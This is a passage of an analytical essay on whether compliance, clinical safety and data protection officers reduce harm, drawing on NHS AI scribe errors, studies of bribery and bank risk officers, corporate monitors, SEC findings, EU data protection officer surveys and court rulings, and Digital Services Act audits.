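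A month later the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published examples of errors made by AI scribes, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told the opposite. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The patient was often the one who noticed the error.

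Healthwatch's examples don't show whether the hospitals had assessed these scribes. If they had, the hazard log might have looked fine, because any competent CSO would list a wrong drug name as a hazard. The difficulty is with the safeguard, because NHS England expects the clinician to check each note before relying on it, and a busy doctor may not spot one wrong word in a note that reads well.

Tim Cooper is a GP who is both a CSO and a clinical director at the scribe maker Heidi. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Cooper argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not more regulation. Training probably would help, and a CSO who is also a director should have some influence in the company. But training is also the safeguard that requires the least work from the supplier, which could instead make the scribe highlight every drug name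 and play back the moment when the doctor said it. Heidi may well have made such changes, but Cooper's public argument is about what doctors should do, and an outsider can't tell what the company's CSO asked the engineers to do.

NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for ambient scribes during 2026 and 2027, in *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Small practices will welcome these examples, but the examples will also make it very easy for a practice to put its own name on a copy and sign it without doing the safety work.

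### The review of the standards

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, shortly before Oskrochi and colleagues sent their requests. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists AI and cyber threats among the reasons for the review. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, CSOs and other experts.

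All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and none thought voluntary compliance would be enough. They also consistently told NHS England that the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient. They asked for better tracking, clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply, and a link to regulators' inspections. The groups included people from the companies and hospitals that would face these checks, as well as CSOs and safety consultants, who might be expected to want them.

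The public consultation in 2026 asked whether low-risk products should have fewer requirements. This could give a CSO with 80 tools significantly more time for the prescribing system. The consultation also offered several options for old software, including longer deadlines and accepting a good record in use in place of some requirements. The QRISK2 error is a reason to be careful with that last option.

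The consultation put less emphasis on enforcement than the focus groups had. NHS England asked what support would help organisations comply, and listed options including templates, training, mentoring and product certification. The list did not include inspections or penalties, though an open question invited ideas for strengthening oversight. In their later paper, Oskrochi's group propose giving oversight to the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals and other care providers in England.

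If future versions of the standards make compliance compulsory, they will settle the argument about what "have regard to" means. But many hospitals in the study already believed they had a duty to do this work, or had never counted their software. Firmer wording would change little for either group unless somebody asked to see the results.

### Whether the work helps when someone does it

The study is good evidence that English hospitals have left much of the safety work undone, or at least can't show they did it. It is much weaker evidence about suppliers because, as Pavard points out, a supplier may have a good safety case that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. The supplier's CSO has the best chance of changing a design, but a researcher would have to ask suppliers to find out how often they do the work.

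Oskrochi and colleagues also didn't read the safety cases that hospitals reported having. They know of some that were barely altered templates, some that nobody had updated after the system changed, and some that a hospital had copied whole from another organisation. So an unknown number of the 17.3% of tools with both reports have poor ones. Some of the unassessed tools may be safe, and the study has no data on how risky each one was.

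Neither their study nor NHS England's review names a product that a CSO changed or stopped. Such cases may well exist, but a supplier has little reason to disclose that its first design was dangerous, and there is no public collection of hazard logs to check.

The NHS offers an unusually good way to test whether the hospital's part of the work helps, because dozens of hospitals may use the same product, some with a DCB0160 assessment and some without. A researcher could compare how often patients came to harm in each group, and what each hospital had changed in the settings before switching the product on. Counting incident reports alone would be misleading, because a hospital with an active CSO probably reports more incidents. A better method would be to check a sample of patient records at every hospital for the same kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or a referral that never arrived.

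## Whether firms with stronger compliance officers behave better

Even if every English hospital had finished its safety cases, we wouldn't know whether the officers who wrote them had prevented any harm. Researchers can get closer to an answer in fields with public evidence of misconduct or losses. American prosecutors announce which companies have paid bribes, and a bank's losses are reflected in its share price. Several studies compare such evidence with the rank, pay or profession of the person in charge of compliance or risk, and their results conflict.

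### Senior officers and foreign bribes

In the most awkward result for supporters of the role, *To control or to compromise* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2021) found that companies whose chief compliance officers ranked higher in the management team were more likely to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The Act bars American organisations and their agents from making certain payments to foreign officials. Auditors also charged companies with more senior compliance officers higher fees, even where no violation had occurred.

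Liu and colleagues conclude that promoting the CCO is a "compromise" rather than a "control", because it can help the company adopt more aggressive policies. This is possible, since an officer who joins the executive team may come to share its sales targets and knows better than most how close the company can come to breaking the law. But a company that sells to governments in many countries faces more demands for bribes, gives its auditors more to check and has more reason to want a senior CCO. Unless researchers measure that exposure well, they may mistake the effects of the company's markets for effects of the promotion.

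Some companies appoint a senior compliance officer only after prosecutors have caught them, so the offence leads to the appointment. Statisticians call this reverse causation, and it can badly mislead anyone comparing firms with and without such an officer.

In a hypothetical group of twenty companies, ten work in places where bribery is common, and each commits four offences in five years. The other ten commit one each. Prosecutors catch the first ten, which all appoint senior CCOs. Over the next five years, these officers halve their companies' offences to two each, while the other companies commit one each again.

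| Invented companies | Offences each, years 1–5 | Senior CCO from year 6 | Offences each, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that prosecutors caught | 4 | Yes | 2 |
| Ten others | 1 | No | 1 |

Every senior CCO halves bribery at their company, but in the second period these companies still commit twice as many offences as the others. A researcher with data only from those years might conclude that senior CCOs make bribery worse.

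Comparing each company with its own past gives the right answer here only because nothing else changed. A real company that has just paid a large fine may behave better for a while out of fear, regardless of who runs compliance. Prosecutors are also more likely to catch a company in an unusually bad year, so the next few years would probably look better anyway.

Settlements encourage companies to appoint compliance officers. The law firm Skadden's *FCPA Enforcement Trends Increased Risk Profile* (2022) describes a bribery case in which a company avoided an outside monitor partly because it had redesigned its anti-corruption programme and hired a new compliance officer. JD Supra's *The CCO Co-Equal to the General Counsel* reports that the drug company Pfizer's agreement with prosecutors required it to "maintain the appointment" of a senior executive who knew the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act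 well. A researcher who looked at Pfizer after the settlement would therefore find an offender with a senior compliance executive, as the agreement required. The word "maintain" suggests that Pfizer already had such an executive when it signed, but that person could have arrived before or after the misconduct.

To find out how much of the bribery result comes from reverse causation, a researcher would need the dates of each promotion and each bribe. Settlement dates aren't enough, because a settlement can come years after the payments. For now, the result is poor evidence that senior CCOs cause bribery, but it also gives no support to the claim that a more senior title is enough to prevent it.

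### Bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

The best-known favourable result comes from banking, where a chief risk officer looks for dangers that could cause heavy losses for the whole bank, such as too many bad mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks with powerful risk officers had lost less in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

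The researchers built an index from six facts about each bank in each year. Four concerned the officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. The researchers weighted the six facts using a statistical method rather than their own judgment of which mattered most.

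The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index, a fairly ordinary difference, had falls about 11% smaller.

The pattern also held from 1995 to 2010, but it was modest. The average fall on those worst days was 4.7%, and the same difference on the index went with a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead, depending on the method. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years.

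Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one can't explain why some banks did worse than others in that year's crisis. The banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay and in how active the board's committee was. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint powerless risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. If every bank had done that, the index should not have predicted losses.

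Cautious banks may simply choose both safer investments and stronger risk officers. This would make the officers look more effective than they are, whereas the reverse causation in the bribery example makes them look less effective. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both by examining what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that had suffered most did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks. That counts against the idea that banks mostly appoint strong officers after a crisis hurts them, and suggests that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk.

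Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to allow for these fixed attitudes. When a bank scored higher on the index, its worst days the next year tended to be less bad. This comparison doesn't account for changes in attitude, since a new, more cautious board could both strengthen the risk officer and sell risky assets. Ellul and Yerramilli think that changing attitudes and the officer both affect risk, and that the two effects are very hard to separate. Their further statistical tests suggest that changing attitudes don't explain the whole result.

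The evidence is weaker for the riskier mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, which a strong risk officer should have kept the bank away from. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the biggest banks holding disproportionately many. If the officers did protect their banks, they may have done so mainly in other ways, perhaps through ordinary loans, where the results were better. An earlier study that Ellul and Yerramilli cite also found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay made mortgages with lower default rates.

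It's a stretch to apply any of this to compliance officers. A bank's shareholders lose money when a risky bet fails, so in the long run they want much the same thing as the risk officer. But a chief compliance officer who stops a profitable bribe saves the company money only if someone would have found out about it. A clinical safety officer is probably somewhere between the two, because a supplier can lose customers over a dangerous product, but only if hospitals notice the danger.

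### An Australian test of the insiders' influence

In *The Open Corporation*, Parker hoped that professionals inside a company would bring society's values into its decisions. She later helped to test this idea in a survey, reported in *The Framing Effects of Professionalism* (Rosen, Parker and Nielsen, 2012). The researchers sent questionnaires to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses and got 999 usable replies. The questions concerned a law on competition and consumer protection, which covers matters such as price-fixing, misleading advertising and unsafe products. The researchers asked that the form be completed by the most senior person responsible for complying with this law in each business.

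Of these people, 85 were compliance specialists and 181 were lawyers. Most of the others were finance officers, business executives or company secretaries. The researchers compared the groups on formal systems, such as training programmes and whistleblower procedures, and on what the firm did in practice, such as whether it always investigated failures.

Firms with a compliance specialist in charge had more of every kind of formal system, while those with a lawyer in charge had more manuals and training only. But firms with specialists had almost no advantage in their actual practices. On a common scale for comparing influences, having a specialist scored 0.07, while having good legal, technical and other resources scored 0.32. Rosen and colleagues concluded that the formal systems were likely to be "largely symbolic".

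Compliance specialists who filled in this survey were in effect assessing their own work, so we would expect their answers to favour specialists. That makes the small difference in practice more striking. Calling the systems symbolic may also be too harsh, since a hotline can be useful even if the firm's other habits are no better. The survey measured how firms said they managed compliance, not how often they broke the law.

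Firms' fear of being found out mattered more than the profession of the person in charge of compliance. Firms that thought the regulator or people outside the firm would probably notice a violation reported better practice. The regulator mostly reacted to complaints, so it often depended on customers and competitors to notice violations. Firms that worried about losing their employees' respect also did more to comply, perhaps because employees see what goes on.

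Reverse causation appears here too. Firms that the regulator had investigated were more likely to have a lawyer in charge. They also had more training, whistleblower procedures and disciplinary systems, but they reported no better practice than other firms. According to Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, the regulator had encouraged businesses to adopt such systems since 1991 and sometimes forced them to, so some firms may not have adopted them by choice.

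The survey gives little support to the idea that a compliance post transforms a firm, but that may be partly because it looked at competition law. Rosen and colleagues suggest that no profession has strong shared norms about competition law, and that a study of workplace safety with safety engineers in charge might have had different results. The same could be true of clinical safety, because nurses spend years learning to see a harmed patient as a failure of care, and few people see price-fixing that way.

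*Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) also emphasises outside pressure. It observes that companies have almost uniformly set up compliance programmes in heavily enforced areas, such as bribery and privacy. Many of these programmes openly tolerate some misconduct, and enforcers' priorities often don't match the firm's main risks. If so, a company could have an excellent anti-bribery officer while no senior person pays attention to a product that is hurting customers.

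Holding executives accountable may do more than giving them an adviser. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) found that an executive accountability system reduced both the likelihood and the number of environmental violations. The firms strengthened their internal controls and invested more in cleaner production. The effect was clearer in firms with weak supervision and a strong incentive to break the rules. This fits the American research on diversity programmes, where holding someone accountable for concrete goals achieved more than training did. But the government owns these firms, so its threats may carry more weight with executives than a regulator's would elsewhere. The study also didn't directly examine compliance officers, who usually don't control production.

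### Health companies under settlement

Corporate integrity agreements usually require the drug companies and hospital chains that sign them to have a compliance officer, and the government monitors these companies. But they all signed because of alleged misconduct, so comparing them with other health companies to test the officer's effect would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

Comparing companies that have all settled makes more sense. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) does this using 193 agreements between the US Department of Justice and listed companies from 2001 to 2019. In these agreements, prosecutors drop or postpone charges if the company pays penalties and promises to reform. The agreements cover many industries, and the later violations counted in the study include medical offences and kickbacks.

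About a third of the agreements also required a corporate monitor, an outsider whom the government appoints and the company pays. The monitor works on site, investigates what went wrong and recommends changes. While the monitor was there, these companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the companies without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

This design is stronger than those of the bribery and Australian studies because it follows the same companies before, during and after they had a monitor. The two groups had similar records before the settlements. Monitors tended to go to companies with more severe offences, but the choice also depended on the presidential administration, since some favoured monitors much more than others. The result held when the researchers also matched companies on the wording of their agreements. They also checked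 whether environmental inspectors had been more lenient with companies that had a monitor, and found no drop in inspections.

The average company in the sample committed 46 violations over the period, so it is not unusual for a drug maker to settle, appoint an officer and offend again. A repeat offense shows that appointing an officer doesn't guarantee compliance, but the officer may still have helped, because the company might have offended more often without one.

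The relapse after the monitor leaves is more worrying for supporters of the required role. Most of these companies presumably had a compliance officer who stayed after the monitor left. If those officers had enough influence, they should have kept at least part of the improvement. The changes lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or had stayed longer. But Gallo and colleagues measured this from how executives talked about ethics on calls with investors, which is a rather indirect measure of a company's habits.

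Monitors also cost companies roughly 2% of their net income. Companies with a monitor innovated less, as measured by patents, even after the monitor had left. Gallo and colleagues suggest that this may be why managers lose interest in compliance once they are free to. Keeping a monitor in place permanently would probably prevent some offences, but it would also lead to fewer useful inventions.

### Whether compliance should report to the lawyers

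The inspector general who negotiates the corporate integrity agreements doesn't want compliance officers to work under the company's lawyers. Boozang and Glynn (2018), in *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences*, trace this view through the inspector general's guidance and settlements. The rule for hospitals and other care providers is that the compliance officer should not be the organisation's lawyer or work under one.

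The inspector general's 2003 guidance for drug makers is softer. It describes placing compliance under the general counsel or the head of finance as "generally not advisable", because separation creates checks and balances and helps keep legal reviews and financial analysis of compliance work objective. For example, if the finance chief approved a suspicious payment to doctors, a compliance officer who reports to the finance chief would have to investigate their own boss. The guidance still lets a small company combine roles. The settlements are stricter, and consistently require drug companies to separate compliance from the legal department and have it report to the chief executive and the board.

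Boozang and Glynn add that the two jobs have been growing apart, because the compliance officer increasingly has to look for wrongdoing and sometimes report it to the government. Joseph Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, gives the example of a CCO who wants to tell the authorities about a possible offence at once, while the general counsel prefers to stay silent until the company knows more. If the CCO works for the general counsel, the chief executive may never hear the CCO's view.

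Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued the opposite in 2010. He thought compliance was mainly about managing processes, and that an experienced general counsel whom the chief executive trusts should give the advice. Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant, replied in 2012 that compliance overlaps with human resources, audit and daily operations as well as law, and that most of the skills it needs aren't legal. Burke sides with Boehme and doubts that many companies have a lawyer of the kind Heineman described. But Heineman has a point about influence, since the general counsels and officers interviewed by The Practice also thought that trust could matter more than the organisation chart.

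Companies differ on whom the chief compliance officer (CCO) should report to. In a 2024 survey that Burke cites, 53% of CCOs at public companies reported to the general counsel and 30% to the chief executive, while at private companies 43% reported to each. In a 2025 survey reported by Compliance Week, CCOs still most often reported to the general counsel or legal department. Drug makers have gone further in separating compliance from the legal department. Just over half of those in a 2014 survey had compliance report directly to the chief executive, according to Boozang and Glynn.

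The evidence for separating compliance from the legal department is mostly about how officers feel. In a survey that Burke describes, 27% of officers who reported to the legal department called the arrangement ineffective, more than double the share under any other arrangement. Officers who thought their reporting line worked were also much more satisfied with their jobs and less stressed. The complaints about reporting to legal matter because unhappy officers leave. But officers naturally like having direct access to the chief executive, and the survey didn't measure whether their companies broke the law less often. Two-thirds of the officers in the Compliance Week survey said that compliance influenced business strategy, but their colleagues might have given a lower figure.

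Comparing lawbreaking at companies that have and haven't separated the departments would be skewed by selection bias. The inspector general makes companies separate them after misconduct, so the separated group would include many known offenders.

The most relevant statistical study is about corporate secretaries rather than compliance officers. The corporate secretary prepares the board's agenda and gives the board information, and in most American companies the chief legal officer also does this job. Critics want to split the two jobs because a lawyer responsible for reducing legal risks might give the board too rosy a picture of them. Aier, Hopkins and Shirley, in *Independent or Informed*, tested this concern using nearly 20,000 annual company records. Companies that combined the jobs had fewer shareholder lawsuits and lower regulatory penalties, although the difference in penalties faded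 when the researchers compared only closely matched companies.

The benefit appeared only in companies with a high proportion of independent directors. Aier and colleagues also followed companies that changed their arrangement. Those that combined the jobs had fewer violations and lower penalties afterwards, while those that split them saw no consistent change. This makes it less likely that the result arises only because companies split the jobs as they grow older and more complicated.

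The well-informed lawyer did better than the independent outsider, which could support Heineman. But the study could just as well support giving the CCO a regular meeting with independent directors, as the SEC already requires for investment funds. In the combined arrangement, the person who knows about the legal risks talks to the board directly, whereas when a CCO reports through the general counsel, the general counsel decides what to pass on.

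Boozang and Glynn conclude that a separate department is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, but makes it more likely. They care more about whether the officer can get information in time, has enough staff, can consult an outside lawyer and must approve how the company resolves a compliance problem. That last power comes close to stop authority, although it covers responses to misconduct, not product releases. The Pharmaceutical Compliance Forum, an industry group, paid for their paper but did not control its content. Compliance officers would welcome most of the recommendations, which are nonetheless sensible.

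### What the SEC's examiners found

The SEC's examiners visit investment advisers, so they can see how the one-sentence requirement to designate a CCO works in practice. In a 2020 alert, their office went well beyond the rule's wording and said that a CCO should know the law, have full authority to develop and enforce the firm's policies, and be senior enough to make others follow them.

Peter Driscoll, who then ran the office, said in a speech that Burke quotes that examiners had noticed firms that filled the post "to check the box" and then gave the CCO no support. Other firms had placed the CCO too low to change anything, for example as a mid-level officer or under the finance chief. Driscoll thought the best reporting line depends on the firm's size, its leaders and the CCO's experience, but that the CCO should at least report directly to senior management.

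This confirms that ceremonial CCOs exist, and the examiners who described them had no commercial interest in doing so. A speech about what examiners notice can't establish how common such CCOs are. The SEC also didn't show that clients of these firms had fared worse.

Some advisers pay another company to provide a CCO instead of employing one. In 2015 the SEC warned of a "growing trend" of outsourcing and reminded advisers that they remained fully responsible for compliance, according to Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?* In 2024 a third party paid nearly 8% of CCOs at SEC-registered advisers, and the share had grown for three years in a row.

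An outside CCO could be an improvement for a firm with six employees, where the alternative may be a portfolio manager who does compliance part-time. The outsider may also find it easier to refuse a request because they have income from other clients. But the SEC's concern from 2003 still applies, because someone outside the firm depends on its managers to say what they are planning. A fair test would compare small firms that outsourced the role with small firms that gave it to an existing employee, not with large firms that have compliance departments.

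An in-house CCO doesn't guarantee honest records either. In July 2025 the SEC settled charges against the CCOs of two advisers over backdated compliance documents and attempts to hide the backdating from examiners, according to Proskauer's *Dos and Don'ts for CCOs*.

### How to find out

A law that takes effect at different times for similar firms would give a much clearer answer. If a government required health software makers in one region to appoint a safety officer in 2028, and those in another region in 2030, researchers could compare how much the number of dangerous faults changed in each region between those dates. A recession or a new programming tool would affect both regions, so its effect would mostly cancel out. The SEC's 2003 rule doesn't allow this comparison because it covered every registered adviser, which left no similar group without a CCO.

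This comparison works only if faults were following the same trend in both regions before 2028 and no other safety rule took effect in just one of them. The safest way to decide which firms must comply first would be to draw lots. Politicians may dislike a lottery, but if they are phasing in the requirement anyway, it is at least as fair as letting lobbying influence the order.

Researchers could also use a size threshold. If the law applied only to firms with at least 250 employees, they could compare firms just below and just above that number, which should otherwise be much alike. They would need to check that firms weren't stopping at 249 to avoid the duty, and that no other law started at 250. The result would apply only to firms of about that size, since a company with 50,000 employees might use its officer very differently.

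Both designs would test whether having an officer helps at all. To test whether a stronger role helps, the law would have to require every firm to appoint an officer. In the first stage, it would give only some officers a direct line to the board or a guaranteed budget. This test would be more useful to legislators, because the banking study suggests that the officer's standing matters even when every firm has an officer.

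The study could still mislead if it judged firms by their official records. A good officer may make a firm's record look worse even as its conduct improves, as with incident reports in hospitals. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the officer, such as surprise inspections of randomly chosen firms. For prescribing software, they could ask the same clinicians to enter the same difficult orders into every supplier's product and count the dangerous doses each one accepts.

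## Whether legal independence protects the officer: data protection and platform compliance

EU law tries to protect the independence of the data protection officer (DPO). An organisation may not tell its DPO how to do the job or dismiss the DPO for doing it, and the DPO reports directly to top management. These protections make the DPO a favourable test of whether law can stop managers from sidelining an officer.

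Suppose a retailer is planning a loyalty app that tracks where its customers go. A DPO who hears about it at the design stage can suggest collecting only a postcode, but a week before launch they may secure little more than a longer privacy notice. The law requires organisations to involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner", but a manager who can't give the DPO orders has a reason to delay consulting them.

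### The regulators' inquiry

In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities investigated how the role of data protection officer (DPO) works in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (January 2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies. Organisations sent 15,108 of these and DPOs only 2,382, so the results mostly show how employers think they treat their DPOs.

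One authority handled 10,257 replies and another only 10. To keep the largest survey from dominating the results, the EDPB calculated percentages for each authority and then took their mean or median, which gives every authority equal weight.

Between 0 and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, said that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the job. These figures are encouraging, but they may understate the risk to a DPO who objects, because a dismissed DPO is no longer there to answer the questionnaire and a DPO who never objects gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Interference was more common. The law forbids organisations to instruct DPOs on how to do the job, but the median share of respondents whose DPO received such instructions was about 14%, and the share was above 20% in eight countries.

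Many DPOs were also missing from the discussions they were supposed to join, and DPOs gave gloomier answers than organisations did:

| Answer (average across authorities) | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted on data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

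The EDPB warns that organisations may have described themselves too favourably. But most authorities surveyed either organisations or DPOs, and only two surveyed both, so some of the gap between the two groups' answers may come from differences between countries.

The authorities asked how often organisations consulted the DPO, not how early, so a DPO who hears about every project the day before launch could truthfully answer "100% of the time". An earlier joint inquiry, into public bodies' use of cloud services, offers more direct evidence about access. It found that in most cases DPOs were not closely involved in the data protection impact assessment, the written analysis an organisation must make before it handles data in a risky way.

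Organisations that reject the DPO's advice often don't record why. The median share of respondents who said they always documented their reasons was 35%.

### Time, other jobs and access to the top

Some DPOs lack the time to get involved. The median share working full-time in the role was only 46%. Across the six authorities that surveyed public bodies, an average of 66% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 91% across the four that surveyed private firms. In Belgium, 61% of public-sector respondents said resources were insufficient, compared with 33% in the private sector. Several authorities also worried that outside DPOs had taken on too many clients.

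A DPO may hold another post, as long as the two don't conflict. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said their DPO belonged to top management. Such a DPO has excellent access to the organisation's leaders but may have to check decisions he or she made. The median share of respondents whose DPO took part in deciding how to process personal data was 17%. These figures show only possible conflicts, because whether a conflict exists depends on what each DPO does.

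The EDPB also found that some DPOs had too little access to top management. On average, 17% of respondents said the DPO was not expected to report to top management, and in four countries the figure was 30% or more. Another 45% said the DPO was expected to report once or twice a year. A DPO who reports only in January can do little about an app that the retailer designs in March and launches in June, unless the DPO can also reach the directors in between.

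The Board's summary, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), calls the results "encouraging". It says that most of the DPOs questioned have the means to do their job, and that organisations consult them in most cases and follow their opinions quite well. This fairly reflects the averages, but the summary presents the answers as coming from DPOs, although organisations sent 86% of the replies.

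Answers on compliance were also more positive in the countries where authorities formally investigated a few organisations than in those that ran mass surveys. This is mildly reassuring, because an organisation that might have to prove its answers should be less tempted to exaggerate. It is equally possible that organisations present themselves more carefully when a regulator examines them individually.

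### What the regulators enforce

An authority can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on DPOs. Many of the cases in the EDPB report concern the easiest breaches to prove. France ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO, and Portugal fined public bodies that had none. Slovenia found about 520 public bodies that had not told the regulator who their DPO was.

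A few authorities went further. The Polish authority fined an organisation partly for failing to involve its DPO in its handling of data. The Czech authority found that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had broken the rules on involving and supporting its DPO. The Dutch authority had never issued a decision about a DPO's position alone, and mostly treated the matter as an aggravating factor in other offences. Some authorities can't fine public bodies, where DPOs most often lack resources.

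Ten authorities had opened, planned or continued formal investigations as part of the inquiry, and Croatia's authority had started 417 enforcement actions. It matters how many of these cases concern access, because if regulators check only whether an officer has been appointed, organisations will mostly just appoint one.

### The lawyer and the works council chair

Two German disputes show what the protection against dismissal covers. In January 2018 the company Leistritz made a woman its head of legal affairs, and two weeks later she also became its data protection officer. In July it gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would outsource both its legal advice and its data protection work.

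EU law protects DPOs from dismissal only when they are dismissed for performing their tasks. German law goes further for DPOs whom a company must appoint, because the employer needs a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. This protection continues for a year after they leave the role. The lower courts held that a reorganisation was not such a reason.

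In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that countries may give DPOs this extra protection, provided a company can still remove a DPO who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly. Germany's federal labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2022), then upheld the German rule.

The CJEU didn't have to decide whether her two roles conflicted. They might have, because a head of legal affairs defends the company while a DPO has to look for its mistakes. The regulators' inquiry found a similar problem with law firms that act as outside DPOs, since clients sometimes also ask them to defend their use of data in court.

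The second dispute involved an employee of X-FAB Dresden who chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff in a German company. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent and its sister companies in Germany each also made him their DPO, so that the group would have one standard of data protection. Two years later the data protection commissioner of the state of Thuringia objected that the two posts were incompatible. The parent company at first defended the appointment, citing an earlier German judgment. The commissioner then threatened to appoint another DPO and warned of a fine of up to €50,000, and the companies removed him.

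He sued and won in two courts. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a DPO must not have another job that involves deciding why and how to process personal data, because the DPO has to review those decisions independently. It left the German court to apply this test to the works council.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht, in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), decided that chairing a works council conflicts with serving as data protection officer (DPO). A works council receives a lot of personal data, for example when it hears a complaint or when the employer consults it about a dismissal. Within legal limits, it decides what information to request and how to use it. The chair takes part in those decisions and represents the council externally, so as DPO he would have been checking his own work. The court left open whether an ordinary council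 member could be a DPO.

The ruling may have deprived X-FAB of a fairly independent-minded officer, since the chair of a works council is used to disagreeing with management. But the conflict rule protects the DPO's judgement from the influence of any second job, and loyalty to staff can distort that judgement, as loyalty to managers can.

The same rule limits how closely a DPO can work with a product team. The privacy officers in American companies who helped to design products were probably useful because they helped to make the decisions. A DPO can advise the retailer to store only postcodes, but one who decides what the app stores and why will be reviewing their own choices. Some DPOs already do work that official guidelines assign to the organisation. The median share of respondents whose DPO drafted and carried out impact assessments was 33%. Those DPOs do at least see the project,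 while some others do not.

### How much the protection is worth

Under the EU minimum, a company that wants to dismiss its DPO for raising objections can cite a reorganisation or poor performance instead, and the dispute is then about the real motive. In a Brussels case described in Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*, a former DPO argued that he had lost his job because of the role, while the employer cited professional shortcomings. He claimed three months' salary for the breach of his protection as DPO. A large company could find paying that much acceptable to remove a DPO who raises objections.

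The German rule avoids much of this argument, because a company needs a serious reason to dismiss a DPO, whatever its motive. But it has a drawback: some German lawyers in the Leistritz dispute thought it put economic pressure on companies to keep a DPO for a long time once appointed. Companies that expect to have trouble removing a DPO may choose a more agreeable person or hire an outsider. EU law protects outside DPOs too, but it would be hard to prove that a client let a contract expire as a punishment.

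Neither German case began with a dispute over a product, so they are evidence about officers' job security rather than their influence over products. The head of legal affairs could keep her job and still not be told about the next app before it became public.

### Compliance officers at the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act gives compliance staff at the largest online platforms a similar independence. Their head reports to the management body and cannot be removed without its approval. Article 41, in Prighter's copy of the Act, also requires the compliance function to have "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Whether its stature is sufficient is a matter of opinion, and so is harder to check than a reporting line.

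Each platform must hire an outside auditor, but in practice its own managers have a lot of influence over the standard the auditor applies. In a report for YouTube's first audit, Google's management took responsibility for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where needed. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final EU audit rules dropped any suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own, although auditors may comment on the criteria. A platform could therefore decide that three compliance officers are sufficient, and the auditor would confirm that it has three. Edelman described a similar pattern in American discrimination cases.

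The auditors may also want to keep their clients. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all the first audits, and many of these firms had existing relationships with the platforms, as Tech Policy Press reports in *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

They still found many problems. In the first round, in 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports received a negative opinion.

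At least one of the rules on the compliance function did better. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* names Article 41(6) as one of the two provisions with the most positive results, though Deloitte has an interest here because it audits platforms itself. Article 41(6) requires the management body to approve and review the platform's risk policies at least once a year. The other provision requires the platform to have a point of contact for the authorities. A positive result on Article 41(6) shows that the directors held the review, but not whether a compliance officer persuaded them to change anything.

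FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, more thoroughly. It examined how X had assessed its risks to society even though the European Commission had already opened a case on the subject. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, FTI wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective assessments. The paper criticizes the big accounting firms for being much easier on their clients.

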